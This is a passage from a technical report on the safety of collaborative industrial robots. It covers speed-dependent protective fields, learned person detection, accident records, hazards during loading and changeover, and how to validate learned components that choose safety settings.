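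Mobile robots depend on this kind of switching. A platform needs a longer field ahead of it when it drives faster, so its controller can use wheel sensors to select the field that matches the speed. At a workstation, it needs a short field, or the table would trigger a stop. That short field would be dangerous in an open aisle, so the controller must reliably detect that the platform has docked.

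A physical marker at the dock is either detected or not, which an engineer can easily test. A learned model that recognised the workstation from camera images would be more flexible, but it might falsely detect one in the middle of an aisle. There seems to be no published trial of a learned model controlling this switch.

### Calculating the speed from the distance

Software can also recalculate the speed limit continuously. It measures the distance between the person and the arm, solves the distance formula for the highest speed at which the arm could still stop in time, and sends that limit to the controller. It repeats this many times a second. With the lathe cell's reaction time, braking and allowance, the formula becomes

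d = 0.36 + 0.9·v + 0.25·v²

where d is the distance in metres and v is the permitted speed in metres per second. The table compares the result with the cell's fixed protective and warning fields, keeping the 1 m/s limit in both cases.

| Distance to the person | Speed with fixed fields | Speed with live calculation |
|---|---|---|
| 2.51 m | 1.00 m/s | 1.00 m/s |
| 2.01 m | 0.50 m/s | 1.00 m/s |
| 1.51 m | Stopped | 1.00 m/s |
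| 1.20 m | Stopped | 0.77 m/s |
| 0.87 m | Stopped | 0.50 m/s |
| 0.60 m | Stopped | 0.25 m/s |
| 0.36 m | Stopped | Stopped |

The live calculation helps most when a person spends a lot of time between about 0.6 m and 2 m from the arm. It can help further when the arm is on the far side of the cell, since a fixed field stays the same wherever the arm is.

Scalera and colleagues (2022), cited by Bajrami and colleagues, worked on safety zones that change size while the robot runs, to make shared work smoother and more productive. Researchers have since looked for other ways to avoid unnecessary stops. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) criticises standard speed filters for assuming that a person keeps moving at a constant velocity. Its method also uses the person's acceleration, and predicts how close the person and robot would come if the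 robot made a worst-case stop. Experiments on a UR10e arm compared two controllers with a standard industrial module. One controller adjusts the speed of the task while keeping the arm within a narrow tube around its planned path. The method needs a good measurement of acceleration, which is harder to get from a camera than position.

Faroni, Spanò and colleagues (2025) explain in *On Using Neural Networks to Learn Safety Speed Reduction in Human-Robot Collaboration* that real installations often rely on static zones or only check whether a person is present. In their simulated cell, the robot stops when a person is within 1.2 m, moves at a quarter, half and then three quarters of full speed as the person gets further away, and reaches full speed beyond 2.4 m. Their neural network predicts these slowdowns so that planners can estimate cycle times, but it doesn't control them.

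### How FreeMove avoided a learned model

Veo Robotics, founded in Massachusetts in 2016, turned live calculation into a certified product called FreeMove. In their patent, *Dynamically determining workspace safe zones with speed and separation monitoring*, Vu, Denenberg and colleagues (2021) object to fixed zones because engineers have to design them for each cell and can make dangerous mistakes. They also object that fixed zones are too coarse to slow a robot only as much as its distance from a person requires.

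The patent describes a method with five steps:

1. Several 3D sensors monitor the cell from different positions. The software divides the space into small cubes, for example 5 cm wide.
2. It marks a cube as empty only if a sensor can see through it to something behind. Where a sensor detects a surface, the cube is occupied. All other cubes are unknown.
3. It treats unknown space as though a person were there. In a less cautious version, it does so only once somebody could have reached that space from an entrance or from another occupied area.
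4. It identifies the robot and its workpiece, then forecasts where the robot could move and where a person could go in the meantime.
5. It slows or stops the robot if the two regions come too close.

The second step deals with a common weakness of sensors that rely on reflected light. Dark fabric may reflect too little light to be detected, and a program that treated a missing reflection as empty space could send the robot into someone wearing black overalls. In Automation World's *Collaborative Robot Safety*, Vu explained that FreeMove would treat such a space, and any space hidden behind the robot, as occupied until the sensors could establish otherwise. This causes the robot to make some unnecessary stops.

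Veo avoided cutting-edge machine learning because it is often less predictable and harder to validate, according to MIT Technology Review's *This company tames killer robots* (2018). The patent suggests using machine learning to find the best sensor positions, but this happens before the robot starts work. Veo's founders, Sobalvarro, Vu and Denenberg, wrote in *Announcing Safety-Certified Veo FreeMove®* that their method could be shown to fall back to safe conclusions whenever a situation was ambiguous. Each sensor had two imagers that checked each other, and the computer had two channels. TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, certified the system to performance level d, category 3.

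Veo did not survive as an independent company, despite certification. Symbotic (2024), a maker of warehouse automation, announced that it had bought substantially all of Veo's assets for $8.7 million, in a deal that closed on 19 July 2024. Veo had raised $57 million, according to Crowe (2024), in *Symbotic acquires Veo Robotics for $8.7M*, and its three co-founders moved to Symbotic to continue the work. Symbotic planned to build FreeMove into its own warehouse systems and did not mention further sales to other factories. The low price suggests that Veo struggled commercially, but it does not show whether the cause was cost, performance or market size.

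Sensory Robotics (2026) has since launched a similar product, SR-1, which uses 3D sensors to slow or stop an ordinary industrial robot as people approach. The company reports performance level d, category 3, and a rate of 1.73 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, or about one every 660 years of continuous operation. Live adaptation can therefore meet the usual reliability requirement for robots. It is much less clear whether a neural network can do so.

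### Letting a neural network find the person

A neural network can distinguish a hand from a head more easily than a system that only measures depth, so it could let a worker's hands come closer to the robot than the worker's face. It could also keep the robot running at full speed while a driverless vehicle passes. However, a network may fail to detect a person in plain view, and without another check nothing would trigger a stop.

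In *KoARob*, Bermuth, Poeppel and Reif cite discouraging early results: one system missed at least 4% of people, another missed 8.5% in the danger zone, and a third took about 0.8 s to process what its camera recorded. In the lathe cell, with the robot moving at 1 m/s, that delay alone would add 2.1 m to the required distance.

CSI:Cobot, a British project associated with Sheffield and York, tested a camera mounted above a cell with one worker and one robot. In *Monitoring RAS operation*, Wang, Wang and colleagues trained a network called Mask R-CNN to draw one box around the worker and another around the robot. They prepared 32,028 images, 3,000 of them real and the rest simulated, and kept a quarter for testing. The software rates the situation as safe if the boxes don't overlap, potentially dangerous if they begin to, and dangerous if the overlap exceeds 10 pixels. It can then slow the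 robot or warn the worker.

Wang and colleagues also repeated the camera calibration five times, found a spread of 5 cm, and showed how to enlarge the boxes around the person and the robot by up to 15 cm to allow for it. But the rule contains no stopping distance. The system first responds when the boxes meet, whereas the lathe cell's scanner stops the robot when a person is 1.51 m away.

The guidance also recommends discarding any detection below a confidence threshold, for instance 80%, "to ensure safety". For a system that stops a robot, this seems to reduce safety, because ignoring a probable person makes a miss more likely. Wang and colleagues point out that a person missed in one image may be found in the next. That helps when an image is briefly blurred, but less when someone is crouching behind a table. They give no miss rate, but they warn that the method isn't certified for industrial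 use and should not be a cell's only safety system, so a conventional safeguard must retain control.

*A Virtual Fencing Framework for Safe and Efficient Collaborative Robotics* (Pippera Badguna, Arab and Kodavalla, 2025) describes a system built at New York University in which the choice of default matters just as much. The robot stops if a person appears in the middle half of the camera image and slows down if the person is in either outer quarter. It returns to normal speed after three seconds without a detection, so if the network failed to recognise a worker bending over the table for that long, the robot would speed up next to them. FreeMove's rule for unknown space would keep it stopped.

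Fraunhofer IKS's *PROTECT* describes a prototype, developed with the production research institute Fraunhofer IGCV, that divides the area around a robot into three zones. The robot runs at full speed when people are in the outermost zone, slows down when they enter the middle zone and stops when they enter the innermost. The prototype ignores automated vehicles so that the robot can keep working while they pass. If the prototype mistook a worker for a vehicle, the robot would also keep working.

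Fraunhofer IKS therefore adds a conventional motion detector, intended to detect people who are partly hidden or whose protective clothing makes them look unfamiliar. This helps when the network detects nothing. It is less clear which system should take priority when the network identifies a vehicle and the motion detector registers movement. If the network does, the motion detector cannot protect a worker mislabelled as a vehicle. If the motion detector does, the robot also slows for vehicles, which removes much of the benefit. The institutes discussed the prototype with manufacturers and the testing organisation TÜV in late 2025. They have not given a miss rate, and their description does not mention a certified device that retains control.

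Bermuth and colleagues published much more detailed results. At the University of Augsburg, they built a cell in which a KUKA robot lifts returned parcels from a pallet and places them in front of a worker, who inspects and sorts them. Five stereo cameras film the worker, and three neural networks with different designs locate the worker's joints, so that one may succeed where another fails. The software represents the person and the robot as two sets of 5 cm cubes, with a wider margin around the head than around the hands. The robot stops if the sets overlap or if either stops updating.

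To test the networks, the researchers labelled 1,100 images of ten people doing this work.

| Network | People missed | Joints located to within 10 cm | Joints located to within 50 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| VoxelKeypointFusion | 0.4% | 82.8% | 99.4% |
| PlaneSweepPosePlus | 0.7% | 86.5% | 99.2% |
| SimpleDepthPose | 0% | 62.5% | 97.9% |

The network that found every person was also the worst at locating their joints. Bermuth and colleagues tried two ways of combining the three networks. The first stops the robot whenever the networks disagree about how many people are present or where their joints are. It would have stopped the robot in 21% of the images, but all the joints in the remaining images were within 45 cm of their estimated positions. The second treats every position that any network estimates as occupied. All the joints were then within 30 cm of an estimated position, but about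 12% of the estimated positions were more than 50 cm from a real joint, so the robot would avoid some empty space.

Neither combination missed a person, which Bermuth and colleagues describe as 100% reliability over a short time. The 1,100 labelled images cover less than two minutes of work at ten images a second. Even if every image were an independent test, this result would be compatible with a true miss rate of one in 370, and successive images of the same person are far from independent.

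The learned system itself stopped the robot during the recordings, and the paper describes no certified person detector as a backup. The robot's slow speed and fairly flexible gripper limited the risk. Bermuth and colleagues place their system in category B, the most basic structure, because it merges the three networks into a single channel. They acknowledge that it has not reached a certifiable performance level and suggest using it first on robots that are already safe to touch.

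### Longer trials and stronger statistics

The Korean robot maker Neuromeka has tested a learned safety monitor for longer, and on a working production line. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (Kim, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes two robot arms that ran without a fence for 5 hours and 10 minutes while soldering cables to 108 electric motors. Workers came to load parts or remove motors about every 12 to 15 minutes. A network used laser measurements to estimate which parts of the space were occupied. The arms stopped if someone entered the working area, and slowed to 70% of their normal speed if someone was only in the zone around it, which extended 0.3 to 0.6 m beyond the table.

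Such a narrow zone would be too small, by the lathe cell's formula, for a robot moving at any useful speed. Kim and colleagues partly address this by keeping the slowed arms within conservative contact limits. They call the monitor a research prototype rather than a certified system, and they report no miss rate for the factory run.

In *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*, Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026) use neural networks to locate a person's joints and predict their positions over the next 0.4 s. Around each predicted joint, the software draws a sphere large enough to have contained the true position in 99.99% of calibration cases. A separate program then uses a fixed calculation, not a learned model, to check that the robot can stop without touching any of the resulting space. If the check fails, the robot continues the last movement the program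 verified, which ends in a stop.

The predicted spaces had a median volume 7.6 times smaller than those calculated with the standard's assumption about human speed. In 265 billion simulated placements, the robot made dangerous contact four times. From that result, Thumm and colleagues calculate at most 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, just inside the range for level d.

That figure depends heavily on how people behave. At least one joint fell outside its sphere in about 1.3% of the predictions, but this was usually harmless because the simulated person was in the robot's path for only 2.3 minutes an hour. A worker who spends half the shift loading parts would be exposed far more. The system also has only one channel and assumes that exactly one person is present, so Thumm and colleagues state that it cannot meet level d on its own. In tests with a real robot, the arm always stopped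 before the person could reach it.

### Is live adaptation worth the trouble?

The possible gain depends on how much time the fixed settings waste. In the illustrative figures for the lathe cell, the best fixed field lost 64 s an hour beside a quiet aisle and 186 s beside a busy one. A perfect live system could therefore recover only about 2% or 5% of the hour, plus any time the robot loses while slowed in the warning field. Kim and colleagues' results are similar. The arms needed 159 s per motor without interruptions and averaged about 172 s over the whole run, so eliminating every remaining interruption would have saved less than 8% of the time.

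A learned system's delays, errors and stoppages also reduce its advantage. Thumm and colleagues' software takes a median of 66 ms to process an image. In that time, a person and a robot approaching each other at the lathe cell's speeds would come another 17 cm closer. The safety distance must also allow for errors in locating a joint, such as the 30 cm errors in the Augsburg system. If disagreements between detectors stop the robot a fifth of the time, the cell could easily produce less than it did with a fixed field.

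Fixed settings have practical advantages that these calculations leave out. A tester can check them with a few stopping measurements, and the employer can paint the boundary on the floor. When the boundary moves with the robot, workers may struggle to tell why the arm has slowed or how close they can safely get.

The case for live adaptation is strongest where people spend much of the shift within a metre or two of a fast robot. Certified 3D sensors with a fixed calculation are the sensible choice there, since they offer most of the benefit without relying on a neural network to recognise a person. Where people enter a cell only occasionally, a well-chosen fixed field, or a few approved ones, will usually be enough.

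## What new hazards arise when workers load or reconfigure the cell?

The robot in the lathe cell works with nobody close to it for most of a shift. People approach it to load blanks, clear a jam, clean the scanner or set the cell up for a different part, and most recorded robot accidents happen during this kind of work. The conditions that the safety settings depend on can change at the same time, because the gripper holds a different weight or more people are in the cell. Settings that a learning component chose for the earlier conditions can then be wrong, even though no part of the component has failed.

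### When robots injure people

Three sources separate accidents by task, at least roughly. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* (Lee, Shin and Lim, 2021) sorts injuries reported in South Korea by type of work. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) is based on a search for robots in descriptions of workplace deaths. *Industrierobotik* (Umbreit, 2021) gives a figure from Germany's accident insurers.

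| Records | Cases | Robot in operation | Set-up, faults and maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, South Korea, 2009–2019 | 369 injuries | 46%, about 170 | Maintenance 43%, about 159; installation or preparation 11%, about 41 |
| Layne, United States, 1992–2017 | 41 deaths | No separate count; 17 records do not mention maintenance | 24 during maintenance |
| Umbreit, Germany, 2010–2018 | Accidents at industrial robot installations | No separate count | More than three quarters while clearing faults |

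The 46% in the Korean data covers what Lee and colleagues call abnormal jobs, not undisturbed production. Typically, a worker removed a foreign object without stopping the robot properly, or the robot moved suddenly while somebody was dealing with an emergency. Records describe the job for 17 of the 24 American maintenance deaths, and in 12 of those 17 the victim was unjamming the machine, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting.

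None of the three sources counts loading separately or reports how many hours people spent on each task. Layne believes that most of the American deaths involved traditional industrial robots, which usually stand behind fences, so people were within the robots' reach mainly when something needed fixing. In a shared cell, people are also within reach during production, so normal production could well account for a larger share of the accidents there.

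The largest collection of injuries is less useful on this point because it is not divided by task. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,076 insurance claims in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*. They found that the robot had power in 522 cases and no power in 202; for the rest, the descriptions were too short to tell. About a fifth of the claims (222) were for overexertion, such as straining a muscle while loading or unloading parts, which no choice of protective field would have prevented.

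Suresh and colleagues also classify three quarters of the claims as involving "collaborative" robots. The label covers applications such as assembly, material handling and welding, and the records go back to 2001, before the arms that manufacturers now sell for shared cells were common. The figure therefore does not show how many claims involved such arms.

### One loading cycle

The table follows the worker in the lathe cell through one loading cycle, including a jam. The last column is inferred from how learning systems work, while the others describe hazards found in any comparable cell.

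| What the worker does | Hazard and cause | Conventional safeguard | What a learning component could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walks up to the table | The arm hits the worker before it can stop, because the field is too small for its speed | A stopping test at commissioning | A field chosen for a lighter blank |
| Reaches in for the finished part | The arm crushes a hand, because the scanner near the floor detects legs and not hands | A light curtain at the table; monitored standstill | Software that misjudges the robot's task and suspends the curtain at the wrong moment |
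| Lifts a blank into the fixture | The worker drops the blank, or strains their back | Safety shoes; a table at a suitable height | More lifts per hour, if the robot runs faster |
| Frees a jammed blank | The arm moves once the jam clears, because it still has power and was only waiting for a signal | Stopping the robot and securing it against a restart | One more signal that can start the arm |
| Steps back and presses reset | The arm starts while a colleague is still inside | A reset button outside the field, with a view of the whole cell | A field that shrinks, so that the controller registers the colleague as gone |

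Jams are the best documented of these hazards. Layne recounts several deaths that American investigators examined. One worker entered the cell of a die-casting machine without shutting it down and was struck by the arm. Another died when a light sensor was tripped by accident and a robotic platform moved. A third was removing debris from a driverless forklift when it restarted. Each machine was stationary or seemed harmless, but still had power.

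The obvious safeguard is to cut the power, and several countries have detailed lockout rules for this, but it is hard to do every time. Taubitz, quoted in the Association for Advancing Automation's *Robot Safety, Everything But Routine*, estimates that about 95% of maintenance tasks after a breakdown need the power on at some point. Older guidance from the US CDC allows a compromise in which supervisors make sure nobody enters a robot's operating area until the robot is on hold, powered down or running at reduced speed.

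Hand injuries are also well documented. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace (2024)* examined 77 severe accidents that American employers reported between 2015 and 2022. The 54 that involved stationary robots caused 66 injuries, mainly finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. The study recommends systems that detect individual extremities. A camera with a neural network might detect them better than a floor scanner, so a learning component could reduce this hazard as well as add to it.

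A good layout can remove much of the problem without software. The Association for Advancing Automation shows a welding cell with two stations, where the worker loads one while the robot welds at the other.

### A field that shrinks around a person

The last row of the table needs a closer look, because the failure can occur even when the software picks a correct field.

Suppose the lathe cell switches between a 1.51 m field for heavy blanks and a 1.2 m field for light ones. Just after the robot puts down the last heavy blank, a worker stops 1.4 m away to look at the finished part. The worker is inside the larger field, so the arm stops. The next order is for light blanks, so the software switches to the smaller field. The scanner now detects nobody in the field, although the worker has not moved. If the controller restarts the arm whenever the field clears, the arm will start moving beside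 a worker who now expects it to stop for them.

The warning field would keep the arm slow, and if the software had chosen the safety settings correctly, the arm could stop before hitting someone who stepped forward. The danger is greater if the worker is bending over the table, because the scanner measures the distance to their legs while their head and hands are much closer to the arm.

According to OSHwiki, a robot that has stopped may resume autonomous operation only when an operator deliberately restarts it from outside the shared space, but a robot under monitored standstill can continue as soon as the operator leaves. Monitored standstill is convenient for loading, but it treats an empty field as proof that the person has left. If the system switches to a smaller field, the robot could restart while the person is still nearby. An engineer can prevent this by blocking any change of field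 while somebody is inside the larger one, or by requiring a reset after each change. Either would delay the cell by a few seconds.

No published accident report seems to describe a shrinking field. The hazard follows from how field switching works, and an integrator could demonstrate it in a few minutes with a test dummy.

### One product changeover

Factories change products often enough that reconfiguring a cell is routine work. EU-OSHA's *Collaborative robot lifting parts in an automotive and industrial supplier (ID1)* describes a Slovenian plant where an arm lifts parts weighing 2.5 to 3.5 kg, 600 to 700 times a day, and holds each one while a worker inspects it. The default program covers about 80% of production, and engineers have to adjust the robot's routines for the rest. The system contains no AI, so people still have to notice what else must change with the part, and they may miss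 something.

In the lathe cell, an engineer ends the old run, fits a new gripper and fixture, loads the program and enters the tool and payload data. The engineer then tests the program at low speed, checks the safety settings and releases the cell for production.

While the engineer fits the gripper, the main hazard is that the arm could move or sink unexpectedly. The usual precaution is to secure the arm and cut its power. During the trial, the arm needs power and the engineer has to stand close, so the controller limits its speed to 0.25 m/s. The arm moves only while the engineer holds down an enabling button.

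A wrong tool entry can defeat that speed limit. Suppose the old gripper was 150 mm long and the new one is 300 mm, but the engineer forgets to update the length in the controller. If only the wrist turns, the tip of the new gripper moves about twice as fast as the controller calculates. When the controller calculates 0.25 m/s, the tip is moving at about 0.5 m/s beside the engineer. A learning component could add to this hazard by filling in the tool data, for instance from a camera image of the gripper. The engineer would then have less reason to measure the tool and might accept a plausible but wrong value.

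### The heavier workpiece

A change of payload can have a larger effect. Suppose the new workpiece is so heavy that the arm can brake at only 1 m/s² instead of 2 m/s². At 1 m/s, the arm now takes 1 s to stop after the brakes engage, instead of 0.5 s. During this longer stop, the person walks 0.80 m further and the arm travels 0.25 m further. The distance formula therefore gives a radius of 2.56 m instead of 1.51 m, so the old field is 1.05 m too short.

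If the old field stays active and somebody walks straight at the approaching arm, the scanner detects them at the usual place and the brakes work correctly. But if measurement error uses up the whole allowance, the arm and the person collide about half a second later, while the arm is still moving at 0.56 m/s and gripping a heavy piece of metal.

The warning field would help, because if the arm began to brake as the person crossed the outer edge at 2.51 m, it would have almost stopped by the time the two met. An engineer can count on this only if the slowdown is itself a safety function, and the field does not help a person who steps out from behind the lathe at 1.4 m.

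The engineer could enlarge the field to 2.56 m, but it would then reach more than a metre into the aisle. The engineer could instead keep the old field and reduce the speed to about 0.58 m/s. Both options reduce production, which makes it tempting to keep the old settings.

People can make this mistake in any robot cell. The usual protection is to repeat the risk assessment and include a stopping test for the new part. A learning component could bypass that protection in two ways.

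A system that recommends settings may calculate every option from the old braking value. The first two columns below list the fields and speeds that the advisory system in the lathe example compared. The other columns show what the heavier workpiece would require.

| Recommended field | Speed limit that goes with it | Field needed with the heavier workpiece | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.87 m | 0.50 m/s | 1.34 m | 0.47 m |
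| 1.20 m | 0.77 m/s | 1.97 m | 0.77 m |
| 1.51 m | 1.00 m/s | 2.56 m | 1.05 m |

All three options are unsafe, but comparing them would not reveal this because they share the same wrong assumption. A reviewer would see slower speeds correctly paired with smaller fields. A single stopping test with the new part would expose the error.

A system that selects settings during operation might never prompt such a test. Suppose it has learned only to distinguish light blanks from heavy ones and has an approved field for each. It would have to classify the new workpiece as one or the other. It would probably classify it as "heavy", which is reasonable, and activate the 1.51 m field. Engineers can prevent this by adding a third outcome for parts the software does not recognise, which keeps the robot still until a person has entered and tested the new values.

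I know of no accident that investigators traced to this chain of events, so it remains an inference, though one based on simple arithmetic.

### A restart nobody asked for

BG ETEM's *Schwere Kopfverletzung durch Roboter*, from a German accident insurer, describes an unexpected restart. When an automatic production machine displayed a fault, the operator stopped it, opened the guard door and cleared the fault. Although the door was still open, the robot inside immediately began to move and hit the operator on the head, causing bruises, grazes and cuts. Somebody had bridged the safety circuits, so the robot could move with the door open.

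Software that reconfigures a cell automatically could cause a similar accident without anyone tampering with the wiring. Suppose a new order arrives, and the software loads the program, selects the fields and operating mode, and resumes production while an engineer is still crouching behind the table to tighten the fixture, hidden from the scanner by a crate. In an ordinary changeover, the engineer who works in the cell usually restarts it, but here the software does.

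The lathe cell suspends its light curtain while the robot reaches through it. If the software activates the settings for that task at the wrong time, the curtain gives no more protection than if someone had bypassed it with a wire, but an inspection of the wiring would not reveal the problem. The conventional remedy still works if the software only prepares the new configuration and a person outside the cell has to check that the cell is empty and press the button to activate it.

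That remedy depends on the person who operates the button. Lee and colleagues give the direct cause of 13 of the Korean accidents as another person operating the robot at random.

### The death at Baunatal

Reports from the time do not support treating a death at Volkswagen's plant in Baunatal, near Kassel, as a case of wrong configuration, although writers on AI and workplace safety sometimes cite it as one.

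The accident happened on 29 June 2015 in the safety zone of an assembly line, and the technician died the same evening, according to Automobilwoche. The Local's *Assembly robot crushes worker at Volkswagen* (2015) reported that he was 21, worked for a company from Meissen in Saxony and was setting up the robot for a new electric motor line. His employer still owned the robot and had not yet handed it over to Volkswagen. When the robot started up, it seized him and pressed him against a metal plate. Fortune (2015), citing the Financial Times, reported that he was inside the safety cage and that a colleague outside it was unharmed.

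The accounts differ on minor points. WTVR's *Car assembly line robot kills worker in Germany* (2015) puts the accident on Tuesday instead of Monday, and Fox Business' *Robot grabs worker, causing fatal injuries at Volkswagen plant in Germany* gives the man's age as 22.

The reports give much less detail about the cause. Fox Business reports that a Volkswagen spokesman said initial conclusions pointed to human error, not a problem with the robot. *Robot Kills Technician At German VW Plant (2015)* adds that the company denied any technical defect and said the machine was not one of its lightweight robots that help workers on the line. Yet Automobilwoche quotes Volkswagen as saying that the cause was still unexplained and the authorities had not finished investigating. Prosecutors were considering whether to bring charges, but WTVR describes their inquiry as a routine step after a non-natural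 death.

*Smart but Safe*, a 2025 paper by Gesmann-Nuissl and Meyer, says the robot acted unexpectedly because of a configuration error. The paper cites a Manager Magazin article, published three days after the accident, for the accident itself but gives no source for the error. None of the 2015 reports described here mentions such an error. "Human error" could include a wrong setting, but it could just as easily mean that somebody started the robot while a person was inside. No official finding on the cause seems to be publicly available.

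The Baunatal accident is therefore good evidence that setting up a powered robot from inside its cage can kill, but it is not evidence that a wrong setting caused the death. Nothing in the reports suggests that a learning system was involved.

### Knowing which settings are active

If software switches between fields of 1.2 m, 1.51 m and 2.56 m, a line on the floor matches the active field only some of the time. A worker who spends a week with light blanks learns that the arm keeps moving when they stand 1.4 m away. If the software switches to the right field when the heavy workpieces return, standing there only stops the arm. If it doesn't, the cell behaves as it did the week before, and the worker has no way to notice that the field is wrong.

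A stationary arm is also hard to interpret. It may have stopped because it detected a person, or it may be waiting for a part or a new configuration. These states carry different risks but look the same from the table. Mistaking a machine for inactive can be fatal. Layne recounts the death of a worker who was on top of a moulding machine's robot, looking for tools, when the machine cycled automatically. A learning component would give the arm more reasons to stop and start, which probably makes this mistake easier to make, though no accident data confirm this.

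OSHwiki recommends that workers be able to see when the robot starts to move and predict where it will go. Gesmann-Nuissl and Meyer describe German requirements from 2021 that users be able to recognise the limits within which a system functions safely, and that the system not give a false impression of safety. An outdated line on the floor would give workers that false impression.

A practical display would show the active field at the table, in symbols large enough to read from outside the field. It should get this information from the scanner, because the selecting software can only report which field it requested. If a fault left the old field active, a display connected to the software would still show the requested one. Painting the largest field on the floor would also help, since anyone who stays outside it is outside the smaller ones too.

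Symbols matter because the people in the cell may not know it well or share a language. At the Slovenian plant, the language barrier complicated training. In Ohio, 98 of the 1,076 claims came from temporary agency workers in manufacturing. Gesmann-Nuissl and Meyer write that contractors often miss the host company's training and don't know how an adaptive system behaves.

### What recordings of normal shifts leave out

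A system that learns from a few weeks of production has many examples of loading and very few of anything else. If a fault occurs at random four times a year, there is about a 79% chance that a three-week recording contains no example of it. Cleaning may take place after recording ends for the day, and groups of visitors may come only once a season. Yet the accident records suggest that clearing faults and maintenance are among the most dangerous tasks people do near a robot.

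The gap matters little in the camera system that Bajrami and colleagues tested, because that system uses recordings only to estimate lost production. The gap could be dangerous if a system used recordings to decide where people need protection.

A network that detects people has a related problem. It may have been trained on workers standing at a table, and then have to recognise a technician lying under the lathe with only their legs showing. Visitors can break a different assumption, such as the one in Thumm and colleagues' system that exactly one person is present.

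Companies could stage the situations missing from their data and record them. It would be simpler to disable the learning component whenever anyone starts cleaning, repairs or a guided tour, and either apply the largest approved field or stop the robot. This requires workers to announce these activities beforehand, and some won't when they are hurrying to clear a jam. Clearing a jam unannounced therefore most needs a safeguard independent of the learned software.

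### Pressure, trust and surveillance

Haste may explain why people reach into a running machine. In the Korean data, the direct cause of 148 accidents was access to a dangerous place. Lee and colleagues link this behaviour to heavy workloads and tight deadlines, although they inferred the link using a standard scheme for classifying causes and did not measure stress. They also examined three risk assessments at large electronics manufacturers, which together listed 70 hazards but did not cover psychological strain.

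In surveys reported by OSHwiki, workers who use collaborative robots experience intense work, reduced autonomy, surveillance and working alone more often than those who don't. This is only an association, which may arise because companies introduce these robots in workplaces that were already tightly controlled. Working alone is also a physical hazard. Layne reports that after the first recorded robot death in the United States, in 1979, the robot kept running and nobody found the victim for 30 minutes.

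*OSH related risks and opportunities for industrial human-robot interaction* (Heinold, Funk and colleagues, 2023) compared five research reviews, covering 492 studies, with the expectations of 27 workers at three European manufacturers. Psychological and social effects dominated both, and the workers' initial expectations leaned positive. At the Slovenian plant, some workers were afraid of the robot arm at first because they had never worked with one. Training overcame their fear, and the company reported that the physical workload had fallen.

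That arm repeats fixed movements, so workers can get used to it. There seems to be no study of how people feel after months beside a robot whose safety settings change by themselves. OSHwiki warns that false alarms can undermine trust and make workers anxious or distracted, while too much trust makes them less vigilant. An adaptive cell could plausibly cause both problems. Unexplained stops in the first weeks could undermine trust, and a long period without incident could then lead people to stop checking. The CDC's guidance warned supervisors that experienced workers can become complacent around automated equipment.

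Surveillance could make the settings worse. If workers suspect that managers will use the camera to judge their pace or punish shortcuts, they may keep to the official route during recording and return to the shortcut afterwards. The software would then recommend a field based on movements that stop once the camera is removed. A company can reduce this risk by agreeing with workers beforehand on what the camera stores and who may see the data, and by asking them which shortcuts they take.

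## How can a component that chooses safety settings be validated?

Suppose an engineer measures how quickly the arm in the lathe cell stops, finds that a 1.2 m field is large enough to be safe for light blanks and signs the acceptance report. This is weak evidence about the software that proposed the field, because the software may propose a different one for the next order.

Validating a configuration means showing that one set of values protects people in one cell. It is much harder to validate the component that chooses those values, because its choices must be shown to be safe for workpieces, layouts and camera images that nobody has listed in advance. Validating the component matters most when it chooses settings at runtime, because nobody tests each choice first.

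The word "validation" can cause misunderstandings between software developers and safety engineers. In machine learning, it usually means checking during training whether a model has converged and training can stop. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), an unchanged copy of the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, warns that passing this check does not guarantee the quality of the finished product. A supplier's statement that its model "passed validation" may therefore refer only to this check and not to any test of safety.

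### Propose and check

Developers can avoid much of the difficulty by having one component choose a configuration and another approve it. The learning component proposes values by whatever method works best, and a short conventional program, the checker, tests them against the distance formula and some fixed limits. The checker can be short because the test takes only a few lines of arithmetic, even though finding a productive field may take weeks of recordings.

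In the lathe cell, this could work as follows:

1. The component proposes a field radius, a speed limit and a set of active safeguards.
2. The checker looks up the braking value that engineers measured for the current workpiece.
3. It calculates the minimum radius and rejects any smaller field.
4. It applies limits that hold whatever the formula gives, such as 0.25 m/s in manual mode. It also rejects any proposal to suspend the light curtain while the robot is not reaching through it.
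5. It blocks a change of field while somebody is inside the larger of the two fields.
6. If a proposal fails, the checker switches the robot to a cautious setting and records the event.

When a new configuration is rejected, keeping the previous one may also be unsafe if the workpiece has just changed.

TR 5469 describes this arrangement as a supervision function that confines an AI system to a safe range. It also warns that the limits can be so tight that the AI system only reproduces the limiter's behaviour. A checker that accepted only a 1.51 m field at 1 m/s would keep people in the lathe cell safe, but the company would have no reason to buy the learning component.

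Propose-and-check works only where a short calculation can show whether a setting is safe. No such calculation predicts the pressure a newly shaped gripper will exert on a hand, so a checker for cells that permit contact could only compare the proposal with combinations that somebody has already measured. Propose-and-check would also help little with barrier layouts produced by reinforcement learning, because checking a layout means running the same risk model again.

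### Inputs that the checker cannot verify

The checker may approve a dangerous field even if its calculations are correct. The table shows five proposals for the lathe cell, all assessed with the checker's stored braking value for heavy blanks, 2 m/s².

| Proposal | Actual situation | Checker's result | Field really needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.20 m at 1 m/s | Heavy blank, as entered | Rejects it, correctly | 1.51 m |
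| 1.20 m at 0.75 m/s | Heavy blank, as entered | Accepts it, correctly | 1.18 m |
| 1.51 m at 1 m/s | A much heavier workpiece, entered as a heavy blank | Accepts it, wrongly | 2.56 m |
| 1.51 m at 1 m/s | Worn brakes that manage only 1.5 m/s² | Accepts it, wrongly | 1.86 m |
| 1.51 m at 1 m/s | A crate hides part of the field from the scanner | Accepts it, wrongly | No radius helps until somebody moves the crate |

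In the last three cases, the actual payload, stopping distance or layout differs from the checker's data. The learning component will often use the same data, in which case both programs can make the same mistake and the checker adds little protection.

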